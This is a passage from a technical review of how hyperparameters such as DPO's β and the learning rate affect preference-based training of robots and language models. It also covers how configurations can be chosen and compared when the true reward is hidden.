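There is some reason to expect the number of models to matter with the voting rule from the offline benchmark. Three models can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the rule can only separate contested pairs from uncontested ones. Seven models can split in four ways, which gives a finer ranking. Shin and colleagues tested this on data from a half-trained Hopper robot and got average returns of 1,025 with three models, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen.

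Those data are a poor test of this, however. In the same paper, an agent that received an identical reward for every step scored 1,193 on Hopper, more than the agents trained with any of the three ensembles and more than the 1,152 of an agent trained on the true reward. If the reward makes so little difference, the number of models used to estimate it can't make much difference either.

### A broader study with known rewards

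In most of these tests, researchers change one setting of their own method on one task and repeat each version three to ten times. This can show that a setting ruins the method, but not that its best value depends on the other settings or on the task.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 policies for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The study covers imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour, and offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, but not learning from preferences.

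Tuning changed the algorithms' ranking as well as their scores. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ when both used settings recommended by their creators or taken from the most similar published experiment, but above it after tuning. Omi and colleagues also identify the most influential settings and find that their importance varies between datasets. The learning rate, for example, matters much more on some than on others. Even so, the researchers derived default configurations that worked well across datasets.

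These results probably apply in part to offline preference-based methods, which often use the same policy algorithms, such as IQL and CQL. But a learned reward has a different scale from the true reward and contains errors, so the best settings for one may not suit the other.

None of these preference-based studies is nearly that broad. The tests of RUNE's ensemble size and LEMUR's clip length used 15 runs each. None of the studies reports both scores that Adkins and colleagues' measure requires, so the sensitivity of PEBBLE, PrefPPO, RUNE and LEMUR can't be calculated from them.

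Simulated teachers would make a much larger study feasible. Trying three values for each of the seven preference-specific settings would take 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration on each of four tasks would make 87,480 runs, about half as many as Omi and colleagues carried out.

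## How much do settings matter when language models are trained on preferences?

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as needing no significant tuning, although developers still have to choose its learning rate and β. Later experiments with chatbots contradict this, since some choices of these values leave a model worse than it was before DPO.

### The DPO loss

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to it. The loss depends on the *margin*,

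$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a single pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\Delta$ in place of the difference between two rewards. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, for any β.

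Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The margin is then ln 4, or 1.39, which gives a predicted preference of 53% with β = 0.1 and 50.3% with β = 0.01. Reaching 95% takes a margin of 29 with β = 0.1 and 294 with β = 0.01. Developers therefore usually think of β as limiting how far the model moves from the starting model, with a smaller β letting it move further before the loss levels off.

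In the original derivation, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β also reflects how noisy the labels are. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$ and the annotators' choices have noise scale $s$, then $\beta=\lambda/s$. Comparisons alone can't separate $\lambda$ from $s$, so a developer who knows how much drift to allow still doesn't know the right β.

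The learning rate doesn't appear in the loss. If training ran until the model stopped changing, the learning rate would affect only the speed of training. In practice, developers stop after one or a few passes through the data, so that speed largely determines where the model ends up.

### Why the two settings are entangled

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

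At the start, $\Delta=0$ and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so the derivative is $-\beta/2$. Plain gradient descent multiplies this by the learning rate, so doubling β has the same effect on the first step as doubling the learning rate. Kruzhilov checked this on Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, and found that the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

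A very small β therefore does the opposite of what the leash suggests. The gradients are so weak that the model hardly moves. To describe what happens at larger values, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops on a pair once the size of the derivative falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ for the margin gives

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)\quad\text{for }\beta>2\tau.$$

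Below $2\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start. The table shows the margins for $\tau=0.0006$, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated from the Qwen runs.

| β | Margin at which training stalls |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

The model moves furthest from its starting point at an intermediate β, about 4.6 times the tolerance $\tau$, and the measurements follow the same pattern. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model was 0.83 per token with β = 0.002 and 0.54 with β = 0.01, and with the smallest values the model barely moved. Because $\tau$ comes from the same runs, the good fit isn't an independent test. The tolerance also combines several things, including gradient noise and training length, so nobody could have predicted the best β in advance.

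### What Adam changes

Those runs used plain gradient descent. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Write the gradient as $\beta h$, where $h$ is everything except the factor β. With $m$ for the running average of $h$ and $v$ for that of $h^2$, Adam changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta},$$

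where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. The factor β cancels unless it is so small that $\epsilon/\beta$ becomes comparable to $\sqrt{v}$.

Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which Adam's steps shrink to half their normal size. At the start of training, this threshold is about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B and 0.00001 for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. Both thresholds fall as gradients grow during training. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.2, at least 900 times higher than either starting value, so in ordinary use Adam removes almost all of β's direct effect on step size.

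β also affects how much each pair counts in training. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is its margin. A pair with a margin of 100 has 54% of the weight of a pair with no margin if β is 0.01, but only 4% if β is 0.04. With the larger β, pairs the model has already learned soon contribute little, and the rest of training concentrates on those it still gets wrong, including any that are mislabeled. Adam rescales the total gradient but doesn't correct the relative weights of the pairs.

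The entanglement also makes the loss hard to interpret, whatever the optimiser. A margin of 200 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 with β = 0.02 both give $\beta\Delta=2$ and a loss of 0.13, although the first model has moved twice as far. Kruzhilov found two such runs on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons labelled by a language model. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used twice the β and half the learning rate. Their losses on held-out pairs were nearly identical, but one had drifted about three times as far from the starting model, and their win rates on AlpacaEval differed by about 14 percentage points.

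Dividing the loss by β fixes both problems without changing which model minimises it. The derivative is then $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at $-\tfrac12$ for every β. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so the loss starts at zero, which makes runs with different β easier to compare. The new loss doesn't produce better models than ordinary DPO with a suitable learning rate, nor does Kruzhilov claim it does. A developer still has to choose β and the learning rate, but changing β no longer changes the effective learning rate.

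### A grid of 142 training runs

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much the choice of hyperparameters matters with Adam. They first trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion (B) parameters, on example answers. They then ran DPO for one pass through about 259,000 comparisons from the Dolci dataset. They trained every model with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths, each combined with a β of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They extended this grid of nine configurations for the Qwen models, up to 18 for the 4B model. They also trained three Llama models on the basic grid, and repeated it for all five Qwen models with comparisons from UltraFeedback instead of Dolci.

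They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges the answers. The other seven, which they call static, have questions with fixed answers or instructions that a program can check.

On the 4B model, the best and worst of 16 configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win 84.5% of comparisons against the worst. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. If the best configuration produced that gain, the worst one ended about 119 points below the starting model and would win a third of comparisons against it.

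The researchers varied each setting by a factor of eight, and a narrower range would have produced a smaller gap. Some of the gap is also luck, because each configuration ran only once, and the best and worst of 16 results would differ even if all the configurations were equally good. But for luck alone to produce an average gap of 295 Elo points, identical runs would need to vary with a standard deviation of about 84 points. That is nearly half of DPO's total gain, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

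Kruzhilov's results make it unlikely that β's effect on step size is responsible either, since these runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with β values far above the thresholds.

### No single best configuration

The table shows the best configuration that Mahadik and colleagues found for each Qwen model on each group of benchmarks. Learning rates are in millionths.

| Model | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | All eleven |
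|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 4, β = 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 1, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 | 0.4, β = 0.01 |

For the 8B model, the best learning rate for static benchmarks is ten times the best one for chat, so a developer has to decide what the model is for before tuning it. The static benchmarks also rank the configurations less consistently than the chat benchmarks do. The average rank correlation between pairs of static benchmarks was between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on the model, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for chat benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues note that the low agreement is partly expected, because the tests cover different skills, such as arithmetic and common sense.

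Many of the best settings are at the edge of the grid. The lowest β tested was 0.01, so the true optimum may be lower.

Tuning a small model and reusing its configuration on a large one worked unreliably, though it would save a lot of computing time. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared configurations were similar among the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With nine configurations, a single correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one correlation.

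Mahadik and colleagues measured how far each configuration fell below the best one, calling this its *shortfall*, on a scale from 0 for the best configuration in the grid to 1 for the worst. Across all eleven benchmarks combined, the same configuration was best for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. On the 4B model, that configuration had a shortfall of 0.997, almost the worst in the grid, but on the 8B model its shortfall was only 0.287. Even a shortfall of 1 may reflect only a small difference in performance if all nine configurations had similar results.

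Models of similar size from different families didn't reliably agree either. The correlation was 0.67 between the smallest Qwen and Llama models, but −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and the 3B Llama and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

Changing the training data had an equally large effect. The next table compares the best of the nine shared configurations on the two datasets across all eleven benchmarks.

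| Model | Best with Dolci | Best with UltraFeedback | Shortfall of the Dolci choice on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |

Part of this may be due to the amount of data rather than its content. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass took 469 steps instead of 2,031. Raising the learning rate fourfold, as in the last two rows, would roughly make up for the missing steps. But having fewer steps wouldn't explain why the best β also rose fourfold. Either way, a configuration copied from a paper that used other data can be the worst choice available.

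### Validation loss and cheaper signals

The DPO loss on held-out comparisons, computed after training, was a poor guide to choosing a configuration when Mahadik and colleagues tested it with 1,300 pairs. Pooled over the five Qwen models, the rank correlation between a low validation loss and a good score was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat benchmarks and 0.14 for all of them. The configuration with the lowest loss had an average shortfall of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.53, respectively, which is about what a random choice would give if scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst. For the 0.6B model, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

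One reason is that losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But comparing only runs with the same β didn't solve the problem. The correlation between the loss and the score on all benchmarks was −0.67 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest, with weak positive values for the sizes in between. These figures are rough because each β had only a few learning rates to rank.

Another likely reason is that validation loss is measured on answers already in the dataset, while a chat benchmark scores answers the model writes itself. A model can learn to tell the two stored answers apart and still write worse ones. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, observed something similar with Mistral-7B. Training curves and validation results looked much the same across settings, but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench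 varied sharply. With DPO, a β of 0.01 did fairly well, other values did much worse, and some left the model scoring lower than before training.

Validation loss was more useful in an earlier set of runs by Mahadik and colleagues, in which a search program looked for the lowest loss over a much wider range of settings, with β as high as 1. Its average correlation was 0.67 with the static benchmarks but still only 0.16 with the chat benchmarks. The starting models also differed, so the wider range may not explain the difference. Validation loss may be useful for ruling out some very poor settings but not for choosing among reasonable ones.

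Chat benchmarks gave a steadier signal, although they depend on the judge. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model judge the same answers. For models of 1.7B and above, the judges' rankings of the nine configurations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6B model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Even when the judges agree, they may share biases.

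Averaging over several benchmarks can also hide disagreements between them. For the 8B Llama model, three of the chat benchmarks agreed closely with each other, but AlpacaEval correlated negatively with all three (−0.17 to −0.42). This may be because AlpacaEval's judge gives a single-token verdict without writing out any reasoning, but the study didn't test this.

The most practical finding is that partial runs roughly predict the final ranking of configurations. After 600 of the 2,031 steps, the correlation with the final ranking ranged from 0.63 for the 14B model to 0.90 for the 1.7B model. For the 4B model, the best configuration at that point was also the best at the end. Running nine configurations for 30% of the training and finishing only the best two would take about as much compute as four full runs instead of nine, plus the evaluations. Rankings taken too early can be unreliable,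 however. In the UltraFeedback runs on the 1.7B model, the correlation on chat benchmarks was 0.08 at step 96 and 0.72 at step 144.

Search programs can save more by using earlier results to pick the next configuration. In simulations based on the recorded runs, the best of these programs modestly beat random search when given eight times as long as a full run takes, with two runs going at once. When given only as long as one full run, none did detectably better than random search, because there was no time to use the results of the first attempts.

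### Why a small model showed little sensitivity

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found much smaller differences. They applied DPO to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. With three values of β between 0.1 and 0.5, accuracy stayed between 89.69% and 89.75%, a difference of about 24 of the 40,430 examples in the development set used to compare settings. The learning rate also made little difference.

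The task is a more convincing explanation than size, though size may play a part. The preferred answer was always the correct label and the rejected answer the wrong one, so DPO did nearly the same thing as ordinary training on correct answers, as Feng and Yang note. The model chose between two fixed labels and never wrote any text, so its answers could not become padded, repetitive or incoherent.

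DPO also improved the model very little, from 89.87% to 90.05% in the study's best run. With a gain of at most 0.18 points, settings could noticeably change the score only by making the model clearly worse, and Feng and Yang reported the best result on the development data, which would hide damage from training for too long. The loss, as they write it, also leaves out the starting model, so β can't control how far the trained model drifts from it.

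The two studies are therefore compatible. Settings matter a great deal when the model writes long answers, which can get better or worse in many ways, but little when preference training can't improve or harm the model much. It is still unknown how sensitive a very small model would be to settings in open-ended chat. Mahadik and colleagues' study gives no clear answer because its judges couldn't agree on which configurations suited the smallest model.

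### Adapting or removing β

Several methods try to spare developers the choice of β. One of the earliest is β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. It recalculates β for every batch of training pairs as

$$\beta=\beta_0\,\big[1+\alpha\,(M-M_0)\big],$$

where $M$ is the average reward margin in the batch and $M_0$ is a running average of earlier ones. A batch with an unusually large margin gets a larger β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point on pairs that are easy to tell apart. The developer now has to choose a base value $\beta_0$ and a strength of adjustment $\alpha$.

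*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a second method, ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair. The method estimates how strongly the model would favour the preferred answer if β had been slightly larger or slightly smaller. If the estimates consistently rise or fall as β increases, the method changes β for that pair. It calculates the estimates by recombining the outputs of the current model and the starting model, so it needs no extra training. It does add a new setting, ε, which is the size of the perturbation to β.

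SimPER goes further and has no β at all. Its loss uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. *SimPER* (2025) defines the loss for a pair as

$$\mathcal{L}=-p_w+p_l,$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are these means for the preferred and rejected answers. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is −0.1. The method also does without the starting model during training, which saves memory, and the paper describes it as free of hyperparameters.

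SimPER's loss has no hyperparameters, but its training still has a learning rate and a length. Nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point, so these two settings alone control how far it drifts. The loss also fixes a choice that DPO leaves adjustable. The gradient with respect to an answer's average log-probability is the mean $p$, so an answer with a mean of 0.5 has ten times the gradient of one with a mean of 0.05. Raising $p$ to some power would change that ratio, and SimPER in effect sets the power to 1 for every model and dataset.

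Liao and colleagues compared these methods with their own, RMiPO, which leaves β unchanged and adjusts the minimum lead that the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. Pairs whose answers differ clearly in how well they fit the prompt need only a small lead, and ambiguous pairs need a larger one. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Method | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned |
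|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| β-DPO | 15.7% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 43.4% |
| ε-DPO | 22.0% | 35.6% | 26.0% | 46.4% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

The newer methods beat DPO by a wide margin in most columns, but the table doesn't show that they are less sensitive to their settings. Liao and colleagues tuned every competing method within its recommended range and reported the best result. To measure sensitivity as Adkins and colleagues do for control tasks, they would also have to report each method's performance with one configuration for all four models. Liao and colleagues concede that RMiPO works only if β is already in a reasonable range, and its formula adds a lower and an upper limit for the required lead.

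*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) proposes a method with the same limit on how much it can correct. The method trains a small network to estimate a scale for each prompt and divides β by it, so that prompts with less certain preferences get a weaker signal. The scale always lies between ½ and 2, so the effective β stays between half and double the chosen value, and the network can't correct a chosen value that is ten times too high. The method also has settings for the size of the required lead and for how strongly to hold the scale near 1.

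Most of these methods also keep the coupling between β and step size. In Kruzhilov's survey of DPO variants, nearly all, including β-DPO, have β as a factor in the gradient. The variant IPO has the reverse problem. Its initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes the first steps larger.

Adaptive methods can improve results and may widen the range of settings that work, but so far they mostly require developers to choose a base value and a rule for adjusting it instead of a single value.

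### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

Developers who use PPO to train a language model on a reward model's scores have more settings to choose. Besides the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, they set batch sizes, limits on each update, and the training settings for a second network that predicts future reward.

Much of the early work on these choices tried to explain why PPO runs failed. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that the reward model's score could keep rising while the answers collapsed into a bad pattern. They identified limits on how far the policy can move as the key to stable training. They also recommended tracking the policy's drift from the starting model and the length and perplexity of its answers, because the failure didn't show up in the reward or the loss.

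Some details that affected training were too small for most papers to mention. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and von Werra (2023) reproduced code that OpenAI had written in 2019 with the TensorFlow library. When they used PyTorch instead, the first updates were more aggressive even with identical settings. This happened because the two libraries' versions of the Adam optimizer apply the constant $\epsilon$ at different points in the calculation. With the usual averaging constant of 0.999, $\epsilon$ is effectively 32 times larger at TensorFlow's first step, which damps the early updates.

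*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a follow-up by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), lists more than twenty such details for training models to summarise posts. One is to give a fixed low score to any summary that doesn't end within the length limit. Huang and colleagues also used a single learning rate for all three stages of training, which reduced tuning. Xu and colleagues (2024) traced much of PPO's performance to large batches, rescaling the estimated benefit of each action, and slowly updating the reference model instead of keeping it fixed.

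Larger studies since then have mostly used rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. Some choices changed the level at which performance plateaued, while others, including how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a model reached that plateau.

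This is somewhat reassuring about the second kind of detail, but it may not apply to preferences. With a checkable reward, a slower recipe can catch up if it trains for longer. With a reward model, longer training can make the answers worse, as it did in AlpacaFarm, so a setting that changes the speed also changes the result. The penalty that limits this also needs tuning, and Dubois and colleagues had to choose different values for human and simulated labels.

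## How can settings be chosen and methods compared when the true reward is hidden?

Lee and colleagues tuned the methods in B-Pref on the true reward, but someone who teaches a robot by comparing clips doesn't have the true reward. If they had a reward function good enough to rank twenty trained robots, they could train the robot on it and skip the comparisons.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, accept tuned results as a way to find out how well a new algorithm can perform, although they generally advise against reporting them. But users can't tell from these results what to expect on a task without a reward function, and those are the tasks that need preference-based methods.

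Tuning also makes the reported number of labels misleading. Suppose researchers report that a robot learned to walk from 500 labels, after they tried 20 configurations. If a program is the teacher, the other 19 attempts take only computing time. A person would have to give 500 new labels for each attempt, because every agent behaves differently and produces its own clips. Even with one run per configuration, that is 10,000 labels, or 8 to 14 hours of work at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The person would still need some way to decide which of the 20 robots walks best.

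Offline methods avoid most of this labelling, because every configuration can use the same set of labels on stored behaviour. But the user still has no score for ranking the 20 resulting policies.

### Do settings carry over from simulation?

Researchers could tune the settings once with a simulated teacher and pass them on to users. This would justify tuning on the true reward if the settings that work best with a simulated teacher also work well with people.

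In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that they had to change their settings when people replaced simulated labellers. They trained a reward model on ten earlier robot-arm tasks so that it could adapt to a new task with few labels. With simulated labels, the method generally matched PEBBLE while using a twentieth as many labels. It chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, which helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. Many of these pairs looked identical to the human labellers, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip pairs, chose more pairs at random, and trained the agent for longer between labelling sessions.

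These changes are sensible, but the experiments with people used only the revised settings, so they don't show how much worse the original ones would have been. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues also needed different settings for human and simulated labels.

Some settings probably carry over better than others. The best size for a policy network depends mostly on the robot, while the best clip length, rule for choosing pairs and training time for the reward model depend on what people can see and how often they make mistakes.

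A proper test would train agents with the same configurations under both human and simulated teachers and have people judge the results. Researchers should report how much performance a user loses by choosing the configuration that was best in simulation instead of the one that is best with people. The correlation between the two rankings can mislead, because it can be low when all the configurations perform about equally well, and high even when the configuration ranked first in simulation performs poorly with people.

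This test is practical for methods that need few labels. Hejna and Sadigh consider about a hundred labels a reasonable number to request. At that number, testing nine configurations with five people each would take 4,500 labels, or roughly four to six hours of work in total. An offline version could reuse the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected, as two later studies have done for other purposes. It would need new human judgements only to compare the finished agents.

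### What a user can measure instead

Without a true reward, a user has four main ways to choose a configuration.

| Substitute | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out labels | Some labels are no longer available for training | Covers only behaviour that somebody has already labelled |
| Score under the learned reward | Almost nothing | Repeats the reward model's mistakes |
| Human comparisons of finished policies | Training every candidate, then watching it | Slow, and too noisy to separate close candidates |
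| Settings fixed in advance | Nothing for the user | May suit other tasks better than this one |

The user can hold out some preference labels and check how often the reward model predicts them correctly. This estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If a model gets 75 of 100 labels right, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two configurations could be due to chance. Holding out more labels makes the estimate more precise but leaves fewer for training.

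The test clips also have to be the same for every configuration. An agent that alternates between walking and falling produces pairs that are easy to judge, while a method that selects uncertain pairs produces hard ones. If each reward model were tested on pairs from its own run, one could look worse only because its pairs were harder to judge.

Even a fair test of a reward model can miss important errors. A reward model that is right about every clip of walking and falling may still give its highest score to sliding on the knees if nobody has labelled a clip of that. In offline learning, the reward model's accuracy also can't help with choosing settings that affect only the policy, because those settings don't change the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to test, and in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments the loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to chat quality.

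Choosing the policy with the highest learned reward needs no new labels. But training already optimises that reward, so this method favours policies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. It would have selected overoptimised models in AlpacaFarm, where the learned reward kept rising after people had begun to like the answers less.

If the configurations train their reward models differently, each policy is scored with a different reward, so the scores aren't on a common scale. The user can fix this by scoring every policy with one separate reward model, fitted to labels that none of the configurations trained on. This model's mistakes will partly differ from those of the other reward models, but they may all still share mistakes about behaviour that no label covers.

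**Human comparisons.** People can watch the finished policies and say which they prefer. This is a more direct measure of what the user cares about than the other substitutes, and it works for any setting. With 200 comparisons, the win rate of one policy over another has a margin of error of about seven points. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten policies at that precision would take 9,000 judgements, or more than 12 hours at five seconds each. Narrowing the field to three policies first would cut this to 600 judgements and 50 minutes, though judging a finished robot fairly may require longer clips.

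People can also miss faults that a clip doesn't show, such as large forces in the joints. Running a bad candidate on a real robot may break something.

**Settings fixed in advance.** Users often take the default settings from published code. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers probably chose those defaults on a few simulated tasks. A more systematic approach is to tune on some tasks and keep the settings for the rest. One benchmark has 57 Atari games, and its creators suggested tuning on five of them. A user could do the same with simulated tasks that resemble the real one, but Patterson and colleagues say that researchers know little about how to pick such tasks. Settings tuned on one task may also do badly on another. In the DPO results, the best configuration on one dataset was sometimes the worst of those tried on another.

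### Lessons from offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning face a similar problem. Their agents learn from stored behaviour because trying out a policy can be expensive or dangerous, as in health care. Yet many studies chose their settings by running the candidate policies in the environment. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) criticise this practice in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* because it breaks the assumption that only stored data are available.

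They looked for a way to rank policies from the data alone. Many of these algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts the return $Q(s,a)$ an agent will get from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. An obvious method is to rank policies by the return their critics predict from the starting states.

To test this, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each task, with different algorithms, network sizes, learning rates and training times. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual return. The critics overestimated returns on all tasks. On the hardest tasks, which involved a simulated humanoid, the critics could make the algorithm D4PG look the best when it was the worst. D4PG trains its policy to choose whatever actions the critic rates highly, including actions the critic overrates. The other two algorithms, which stay closer to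 the stored behaviour, had more realistic critics.

A method called fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave better rankings. It keeps the finished policy $\pi$ fixed and trains a new critic on the stored data, moving each prediction $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big),$$

which is the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for what the policy would do next. For the two algorithms that stay close to the data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the ranking remained poor.

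FQE has settings too, such as the size and learning rate of the new critic, so a user has to tune FQE before using it to choose other settings. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They developed a practical version of BVFT, which ranks critics without training another network.

BVFT checks whether a critic's predictions are consistent with the rewards and its predictions one step later. The simplest check squares the mismatch at every stored step, but this gives correct critics large errors when outcomes are random. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, the correct prediction is 5, which is off by 5 every time. BVFT avoids this by taking two critics at a time and grouping the stored steps so that neither critic's predictions vary much within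 a group. It then averages the outcomes in each group before comparing them with the prediction. In the example, the average outcome is close to 5, so the correct critic has almost no error. Each critic's final score is its largest error across all pairings.

BVFT has one setting, which determines how similar predictions must be to count as equal. Zhang and Jiang choose it automatically by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest error. On some Atari games, BVFT needed a twentieth of the data FQE needed. It worked less well on tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, where the critics were often poor. For those tasks, Zhang and Jiang produce several new critics with methods like FQE and choose among them with a variant of BVFT.

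Both FQE and BVFT need a recorded reward for each stored step, which a user of preference learning doesn't have. The user could fill in the rewards with a reward model, but FQE would then correct only the critic's optimism, not the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives too much reward for sliding on the knees, even a perfect critic will predict a high return under that model for a robot that slides.

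Paine and colleagues propose a use for these rankings that transfers more easily to learning from preferences. They use the estimates only to shortlist policies, which the user then tries in the real environment. With preferences, a separate reward model could produce the shortlist and people could choose from it. The shortlist only has to contain a good policy, so the reward model can misorder some policies without much harm.

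### The best of ten equal settings

When researchers choose the configuration with the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the configuration is, even if it measures the true reward. Suppose ten configurations all have a true mean of 50. Researchers train each with five seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10. Each average then has a standard error of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen configuration will score about 57 on average, with the extra seven points due entirely to chance.

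Patterson and colleagues call this *maximisation bias*. It grows with more configurations and shrinks with more seeds. The table gives the average bias for equally good configurations under the same assumptions.

| Configurations tried | 3 seeds each | 5 seeds each | 20 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

If two equally good methods both have a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, and researchers try ten configurations of their own method but run the competitor with its published settings, their method will lead by seven points on average. Trying ten configurations of both methods removes this advantage if their results are equally variable. But if one method has a standard deviation of 20, trying ten configurations inflates its score by 14 points instead of seven, so the less reliable method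 still looks better.

A simple remedy is to train the winning configuration again with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. In the example, the new average would be close to 50. Patterson and colleagues recommend this as a reasonable starting point, but note that it discards the runs used for selection and ignores the possibility that the wrong configuration won. A hundred fresh runs give a precise score for the chosen configuration, but a better configuration may have lost through bad luck in its first five runs.

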